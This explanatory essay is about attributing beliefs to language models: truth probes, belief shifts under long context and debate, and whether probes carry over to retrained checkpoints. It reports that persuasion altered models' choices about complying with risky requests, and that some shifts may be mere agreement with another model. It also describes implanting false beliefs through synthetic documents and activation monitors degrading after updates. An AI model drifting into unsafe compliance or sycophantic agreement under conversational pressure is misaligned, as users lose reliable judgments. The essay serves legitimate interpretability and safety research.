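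Lampinen and colleagues favour a third interpretation, that the activations reflect the role the model is playing. This explains the argument between the two copies, and why replaying another model's conversation had much the same effect as letting Gemma write its own replies. However, playing a role doesn't always have this effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B, when told to be a historical figure such as Darwin, identified itself as that person every time. Yet false claims the person would have accepted, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether, still scored close to false claims the person would have rejected on a truth probe. The two studies used different models and subjects, and the Gemma conversations built up a role over several turns, while Llama was given one in an instruction, so it is hard to say which difference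 mattered.

Finally, the direction may never have tracked belief. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when they strengthened it. After the chakras conversation, strengthening it made Gemma more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras, but this reversal did not occur after the consciousness conversation. Tests on short prompts alone would not have shown what the direction would do in a long conversation. *Representations in Motion* (2026) studies how truth directions change from one layer to the next, and questions another assumption behind such probes.

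The results fit best with a direction that marks what is correct to say in the current role. If so, "Gemma believes that chakras have spiritual power" could be a fair report about the character but would be a poor one about the weights, which produce the usual answers again in the next conversation. This conclusion is tentative because the study used only a few conversations. It also measured the main activations after the answer, so it didn't show that they caused the answer. The smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, hardly changed.

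### What a model says and what it chooses

A long context can also change a model's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models a question, had them debate or read, and asked again. They measured *stated belief* by the model's answer and *behaviour* by the tool it chose for a related task. For example, a model that supports veganism might be expected to choose a vegan restaurant.

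The debates and the attempts at persuasion lasted ten rounds and covered moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. The reading consisted of political texts of up to 80,000 words, and in the research task the model searched for material itself. The table gives the share of answers and choices that changed for some of the models:

| Model | Activity | Stated belief changed | Behaviour changed |
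|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5 | Persuasion by another model | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | Reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4 | Research | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5 | Research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

If a debate only persuaded a model to use the word "harmful" more narrowly, its statements about harm would change, but its choices should stay much the same. GPT-5's results after persuasion are consistent with this explanation, and also with GPT-5 merely agreeing with the other model. Claude's choices changed more often than its statements, so a change in wording can't fully explain its results. Over ten rounds of persuasion, most changes in the models' statements came early, while their choices kept changing.

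The percentages don't show whether a model that changed its answer to a question also changed its choice on the same question. They also need to be compared with how often a model would change its answer if asked twice with nothing in between. Geng and colleagues left the study of internal representations for later work. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which tests factual answers after conversational pressure, also treats a changed response as insufficient evidence that the model's internal representation changed.

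In a further test, Geng and colleagues took conservative texts that had changed 90% of Grok 4's answers on a selection of political topics. For each topic, they blanked out the 200 sentences closest to it in meaning. The texts still changed 90% of the answers. This is a problem for the view that the models were responding to evidence. Someone who changed their mind about gun control after reading a book with the passages on gun control removed would not be responding to arguments about gun control. The remaining sentences could still have contained relevant reasons, because the researchers used a simple measure of similarity to choose which ones to blank out. But the result suggests that the general tone of a text can be enough to change what a model says.

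### Familiar words with new relations

A prompt can also give a familiar word a new use. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) mention a company that announces a product called "strawberry". A model that reads the announcement should stop treating the word as a fruit's name. To study this in a simpler setting, they placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid and moved at random between neighbouring squares, listing the word on each square they reached. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the list.

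With a long enough list, the activations for the words came to mirror the grid. The researchers measured this with the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the activations h of neighbouring words:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, so the energy falls as neighbours move closer together. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting an allowed next word. In a similar test with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a late one.

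Old relations sometimes persisted. When the researchers put the days of the week in a scrambled order, the two main dimensions of variation in the activations still showed the ordinary week. The new order appeared in the third and fourth dimensions, and with enough context the model followed it well. The model therefore represented both orders at once, and an observer who looked only at the two main dimensions would have missed the new one.

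On a conceptual role theory, which partly inspired the study, "apple" has acquired a new meaning in this context because it has new connections. A causal theorist needn't agree, since the list makes no claims and gives the word nothing new to refer to. Models also have trouble using the new connections. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2 13B. The models could continue a list in their own unfinished answer, but they struggled when the list was in the user's message and they had to begin a new answer. Their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

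In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply it to another word. They did poorly, although some were right over 75% of the time on a small grid when the prompt gave every word's coordinates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better than the open models when the words were in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models solved almost every problem when given the coordinates.

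In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, the smaller models represented the new relations, but those representations largely failed the use criterion. This suggests that a few messages in which people happen to use "Tarn" for the second firm's program are a poor way to change how Ines's model uses the name. She would do better to tell the model outright that "Tarn" now names a different program, and then check its advice.

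### A new Pope and an old answer

In other cases the context contains no news of a change. RNZ (2025), the New Zealand broadcaster, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini answered "Francis" when journalists in Finland and the Netherlands asked, "Who is the Pope?", although Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes an assistant that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's Chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.

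The tests took place in late May and early June 2025, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the full report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. The journalists asked the assistants to use particular broadcasters as sources where possible, so an assistant may have relied on an old article rather than outdated information in its weights. But suppose the answer did come from the weights, and training had ended while Francis was alive.

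"Francis is the Pope" was true when people wrote the training text. If the model learned that Francis was Pope *at that time*, its belief is old but still true. If it learned that Francis is Pope in the present, whenever that is, its belief became false when he died. Ines could test this by telling the model today's date and asking whether its answer might have changed. If the model replies that its information ends earlier, it is treating what it learned as true of a particular time. If it still answers "Francis" without hesitation, it is treating the end of its training as the present. Either way, the answer it gave in June was false, because the journalists were asking about June.

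A title such as "the Pope" keeps the same meaning and stands for whoever holds the office, whereas a name such as "Tarn" changes its reference only when people start using it differently. The report "The model believes that the Pope was born in Buenos Aires" can therefore be read in two ways. If it is about Francis, it attributes a true belief. If it is about whoever is Pope, it attributes a belief that was true when Francis was Pope but is false now that Leo, who was born in Chicago, holds the office. It would be wrong to say that the model believes *of Leo* that he was born in Buenos Aires. If the training text mentioned Robert Prevost, as Leo was called before his election, the model may even correctly believe of him that he was born in Chicago.

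When the name "Tarn" passed to a new program, the model kept a true belief about the old program and had no belief about the new one. When an office has a new holder, a model can have a true belief about the former holder and a false one about who holds the office now, which is what someone asking "Who is the Pope?" wants to know.

### A new model under an old name

The subject of a belief report can also change. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 was replacing GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT, but the product kept its name. Ines could have said, "ChatGPT believes that Tarn encrypts its backups," in July and again in September, when ChatGPT had a different default model.

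If "ChatGPT" in her sentence stands for whatever model the product runs on, then, like "the Pope", it can refer to different individuals at different times. Her two reports are about different models, so the second may be false even if the first is true. Both could be true, since the two models may have learned about Tarn from the same manual. But "ChatGPT *still* believes that Tarn encrypts its backups" would be misleading, because neither model held the belief throughout.

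If "ChatGPT" means the product, the subject stays the same when the model changes, much as a central bank can still expect inflation to fall after its governor changes. But less connects the product's earlier and later views. A bank keeps its staff, records and published forecasts. The product may keep its instructions and some stored notes about users, but what it says about Tarn probably comes mostly from the new weights. Ines therefore has to test it again, even if the product counts as the believer.

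Third, she might mean the assistant in one long conversation that began before the replacement and continued after it. Chalmers might count one subject here, while Beckmann and Butlin would count two. If GPT-4o recommended Tarn early in the conversation, GPT-5 might keep recommending it because the recommendation is in the context, even if it would not recommend Tarn in a new conversation. The report "ChatGPT believes that Tarn encrypts its backups" could then be true of this conversation but false of the new weights.

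Comparisons over time have the same problem. In the EBU report, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of BBC tests on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. This is useful to someone choosing a product, but it doesn't show that any one model improved. The report also notes that the researchers used the free versions "this time", so the names may have referred to different systems in the two rounds even without updates.

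### "I" and "the latest model"

Some expressions have a fixed meaning but stand for different things depending on who uses them and when. "I" stands for whoever is speaking, and "today" for the day of speaking. David Kaplan called the fixed rule an expression's *character*, and what the rule yields on a given occasion its *content*.

"The latest model" refers to different models at different times. If Ines writes, "The latest model believes that Tarn encrypts its backups," her report is about the newest model at the time of writing. A colleague who repeats the sentence after the next release is talking about a different model. The expression also causes trouble in that-clauses. A model's training text mostly comes from before its own release, so the model may name a predecessor when asked for the developer's latest model. If the developers instead train it to say, "I am the latest model,"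 the sentence is true at launch and becomes false when a successor is released, although the weights and the meanings of the words stay the same.

"I" is harder, because it is unclear who is speaking. "I was released in March" can be true of the weights but not of an instance that began this morning. "I recommended Tarn to you yesterday" may be true of the product but false of that instance. A reporter who writes "The model believes that *it* recommended Tarn" has to decide which of these "it" refers to.

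A model can go on giving the same name while other parts of its persona change. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes of persona in long coding sessions, includes 25 questions about the model itself. In the six models whose answers drifted, answers to identity questions such as "Who are you?" and "What is your name?" drifted least, by an average of 0.09 on the benchmark's scale. Answers about preferences drifted by 0.42, and those in a category called "relational" by 0.63.

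In the Gemma experiment, the researchers replaced the original model's name in the consciousness conversation with "Gemma" and had Gemma write the next answer. The original model had written the earlier assistant lines. If "I" refers to whichever model produced the word, it referred to the original model in those lines and to Gemma in the next answer. If it refers to the character in the conversation, its referent stayed the same throughout. The same ambiguity could arise in a ChatGPT conversation that continued across the change to GPT-5. If GPT-5 wrote "As I said earlier, Tarn encrypts its backups", the sentence would be true of the assistant in the thread but false of GPT-5, because an earlier model had written the statement about Tarn.

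## Whether a belief detector still works on the next version

Researchers in effect use a truth probe to report a model's beliefs. If Ines's probe gives "Tarn encrypts its backups" a score of 0.97, she concludes that the model represents that sentence as true. But she fitted the probe to one checkpoint, which the developers may soon replace. If she uses the same probe on the successor and the score drops to 0.4, the model's belief may have changed, or the probe may have stopped working.

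### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher can run the same sentences through the new model and score its activations with both the old probe, left unchanged (a *frozen* probe), and a probe fitted on the new model (a *refitted* probe). If only the refitted probe does well, the new model still has the information the old probe read but represents it differently. If both fail, the new model has either lost the information or stores it in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

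A picture in two dimensions shows how information can survive a move, though real activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose that in the old model the activations for true sentences cluster around the point (2, 0) and those for false sentences around (−2, 0). The probe reads the first coordinate and calls a sentence true if the number is above 0. Retraining could do any of the following:

- Rotate both clusters by 30° around the centre, to (1.73, 1) and (−1.73, −1). The frozen probe reads 1.73 and −1.73, so it still works.
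- Rotate them by 90°, to (0, 2) and (0, −2). The frozen probe reads 0 for both and can only guess. A refitted probe reads the second coordinate and works perfectly.
- Move both clusters three units to the right, to (5, 0) and (1, 0). True sentences still score higher than false ones, but the frozen probe now calls everything true. Only its cut-off needs to change.
- Merge the clusters. No refitted probe can then separate them.

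Suppose the new activations are h′ = Ah + c, where A is a matrix that rotates or stretches the space without flattening it, and c is a shift. If the old probe's weights were w, the new weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw give every sentence its old score plus a constant, because w′ · h′ = w · h + w′ · c. Refitting can therefore always restore a linear probe after such a change. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that, among simple probes, only polynomials up to a fixed degree have this property, and linear probes are the simplest of them.

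### Truth probes after instruction tuning

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and refitted truth probes on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example dialogues, and the Instruct model, which had been through every stage of post-training. Their probe's direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. They fitted it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the percentage of statements that each probe classified correctly.

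| Test statements | Base model, own probe | Fine-tuned model: own probe / base probe | Instruct model: own probe / base probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 / 85.3 | 94.7 / 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 98.5 / 98.9 | 95.2 / 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 / 93.1 | 88.7 / 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 / 95.6 | 98.8 / 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 / 97.0 | 96.2 / 95.1 |
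| General facts | 77.1 | 77.6 / 77.7 | 82.5 / 80.9 |

The frozen probe scored at most 2.3 points below the new model's own probe, and sometimes it scored higher. This is possible because neither probe had been fitted on the kind of statement in the test. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the later models still used the base model's truth direction. Adding that direction to a later model's activations changed its "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as much as adding the model's own direction did. This result is better evidence of a lasting belief-like state than the probe's accuracy, but the test covered only simple statements that the model had to label.

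The direction for *refusing* harmful requests did not carry over from the base model to the Instruct model. The Instruct model refused every harmless request in the test when the researchers added its own refusal direction to its activations, but only 8% when they added the base model's.

### How far a direction can rotate

Tsatsos (2026) measured this movement in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The probes detect harmful requests, not truth, so the results bear on belief reports only by analogy. Tsatsos fitted them on 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Each of four base models had two successors, an instruction-tuned model from its developer and a *distilled* model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared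 with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

The table shows how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated, then the AUROC of the frozen probe and of a refitted probe.

| Base model (AUROC of its own probe) | Distilled: rotation, frozen / refitted | Instruction-tuned: rotation, frozen / refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | 34.9°, 0.875 / 0.881 | 33.6°, 0.872 / 0.899 |
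| Llama 3.1 8B (0.908) | 35.1°, 0.897 / 0.930 | 24.2°, 0.925 / 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | 31.2°, 0.903 / 0.923 | 17.4°, 0.926 / 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | 30.5°, 0.942 / 0.958 | 17.1°, 0.938 / 0.948 |

A rotation of 30° weakens a probe only slightly. If the two groups of prompts form equal round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them, which is 87% at 30°. If the centres of the clouds are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89. The frozen probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation in the distilled models, which is more than this predicts. One likely reason is that a probe registers only movement along its own weights, so a rotation in other directions doesn't affect it.

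The rotation also had little to do with harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. So a measured rotation is weak evidence that a model has changed its view of anything in particular.

The cut-off was less reliable than the ranking. On a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. If the same happened to a truth probe, it could still rank "Tarn encrypts its backups" above most false sentences but change its label from "false" to "true". Ines should compare the sentence's rank among others before and after retraining, as well as its score.

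### Beliefs moved from one checkpoint to another

Researchers can also carry over the belief itself, instead of the probe. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call their method *grafting*. They fine-tune the base model on synthetic documents, record how each weight changes, and add those changes to the post-trained model:

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ

Here θ_post is the weights of the post-trained model, and Δ is the weight changes learned on the base model. The aim is to see what effect the documents would have had if they had been part of the original training, without repeating the expensive stages that followed. The usual method instead fine-tunes the post-trained model directly.

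Grafting mostly worked. For five false claims, it raised Qwen3-14B's belief score from 10 to 82 out of 100, compared with 93 after direct training. Other experiments used documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its assistant, PRISM-4. The researchers asked the model about each name and measured belief by the probability it gave to "real" compared with words like "fictional". After grafting, Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B both gave the invented names about a 98% chance of being real, slightly more than after direct training. A set of changes learned on OLMo-3-32B before post-training also affected behaviour at every later checkpoint tested, although usually less than direct training did.

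This is independent evidence that post-training leaves much of a model's representation in place. A frozen probe only has to read the new model's activations, but a graft works only if the new model can use changes fitted to the old one.

Direct training had a side effect that Nutter and colleagues call *reality drift*. It raised the probability Qwen gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%, while grafting raised it to 25%. The researchers then applied truth probes fitted on the unmodified post-trained model. The table shows the probes' average AUROC on unrelated facts, such as translations and the locations of cities, and on statements about whether people and things are real.

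| Model | Unrelated facts: unmodified / grafted / directly trained | What is real: unmodified / grafted / directly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.75 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 |

A working probe could still have an AUROC of 0.65, because the AUROC compares the probe's output with the world, not with what the model believes. If the model has come to treat Harry Potter as real, a perfect belief detector should give "Harry Potter exists in the real world" a higher score, and its AUROC should fall. The high scores on unrelated facts suggest that the probe still worked reasonably well and that much of the drop reflects a change in the model. This isn't certain, because those facts were also used to fit the probe, and under one of the other prompts the directly trained Qwen models averaged only 0.90 on them.

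### Which kinds of training matter

All three studies found that a pattern learned on one checkpoint can remain usable on a later one, even after heavy retraining. Instruction tuning and distillation change how a model responds across many kinds of tasks, but they aren't designed to change its answers about which country a city is in. Training on synthetic documents is designed to change what the model accepts as true, and the frozen probe's classifications changed most on the questions that this training had affected.

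Post-training also seems to preserve a model's ability to recognise harmful requests better than it preserves the mechanism for refusing them. Although developers train assistants to refuse such requests, the frozen probes still detected them after this training. The base model's refusal direction, however, had little effect on the Instruct model.

Some frozen probes do fail. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning made them less accurate, and that training aimed at privacy did the most damage to probes for private information. Refitting the probes restored most of the lost accuracy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation of the space corrected only about half of that drift, and correcting the rest also required stretching the space. But *Fast and Accurate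 Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe fitted at step 400,000 of training to predict Apertus-8B's task performance still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. The number of training steps is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe needs refitting.

A working probe can also miss a change in how the model uses what it represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on statements with and without "not". Probes could read the truth of the statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use that information in their answers until post-training corrected this. A probe would have given the same readings before and after post-training. Schwitzgebel would say that these models acquired some of the dispositions of belief during post-training, since they had not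 consistently given the right answer before.

### What a probe cannot show

If a belief detector still works on the next version of a model, that shows at most that an internal pattern has persisted, and the pattern may now be about something different.

Suppose developers fine-tune Ines's model on a long new manual for a program called Tarn. In one case, the first firm is still in business and wrote the manual about old Tarn. In the other, the second firm has bought the name and wrote the manual about new Tarn, falsely claiming that it encrypts its backups. By coincidence, the two manuals match word for word, so identical training produces identical weights. Every probe, frozen or refitted, gives the same score in both cases. But if the manual is now the main source of what the model associates with the name, then on Evans's account the model's "Tarn" refers to old Tarn in the first case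 and new Tarn in the second. Its belief that Tarn encrypts its backups is therefore true in the first case and false in the second.

Real manuals seldom match like this, and a probe might well detect that a model associates Tarn with the second firm. That would be useful evidence about where the name came from, but as with Luke and Peano, what a speaker associates with a name doesn't determine what the name refers to.

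Probes can even transfer between models with no shared history. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. If two firms had trained their models on texts about different programs called Tarn, a probe might work on both models even if they shared no beliefs about either program.

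Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can reply that narrow content is enough for that, provided the probe reads a state that the model uses.

This reply is right about the text a model produces, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model is mistaken also needs to know what its belief is about. Someone investigating deception needs to know this too, because a model with a true belief about old Tarn may mislead a clinic about new Tarn without knowing it. The same information helps show whether a new version has changed its belief, since the old version may have been right to accept the sentence as a claim about old Tarn and the new one right to reject it as a claim about new Tarn.

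### Checking a report about a retrained model

Suppose Ines's model has been retrained and she wants to know whether she can still report that it believes Tarn encrypts its backups. She can check this in four steps.

1. *Refit the probe.* She should apply the old probe to the new model and then fit a new one, using facts that the retraining is unlikely to have affected. She should leave sentences about Tarn out of the fitting. If she labelled them according to what is true of the program she has in mind, the new probe might learn to find that truth in the activations whether or not the model accepts it. She should also compare the probe's result with the model's answers and advice, since the model may no longer use the state that the probe reads.

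2. *Test alternative names.* Nutter and colleagues referred to their invented assistant as "PRISM-4", "PRISM-4 by Nexus Research" and "Nexus Research's flagship assistant", among other phrases. Ines can likewise try "Tarn", "Corrie" if the program has that second name, and "the backup program that the first company sold". She should run the same tests on the old checkpoint, because a disagreement between names that was already there can't be a result of the retraining. If only the answers about "Tarn" have changed, the name may have acquired a new use, or the model may have failed to apply a new belief under the other names.

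3. *Trace what the new training text is about.* She needs to find the passages that mention Tarn and establish who wrote them, when, and about which program. For synthetic documents, she should look at the description that the developers gave to the model that wrote them. A search for the word alone won't do, since the same name could stand for either program or for the river. If the developers won't release the text, she can still report which sentence the model accepts, but not which program its belief is about.

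4. *Restate the that-clause in dated or descriptive words.* If the new text is about old Tarn, or doesn't mention Tarn at all, and the earlier tests show no change, she can write, "The retrained model believes that the backup program the first company sold under the name 'Tarn' encrypts its backups." If the new text is mainly about new Tarn, she may have to report a belief about the second firm's program instead. In either case she should add the checkpoint, the date of the test and the exact sentence the model accepted, so that the next person can repeat the test on the next version.
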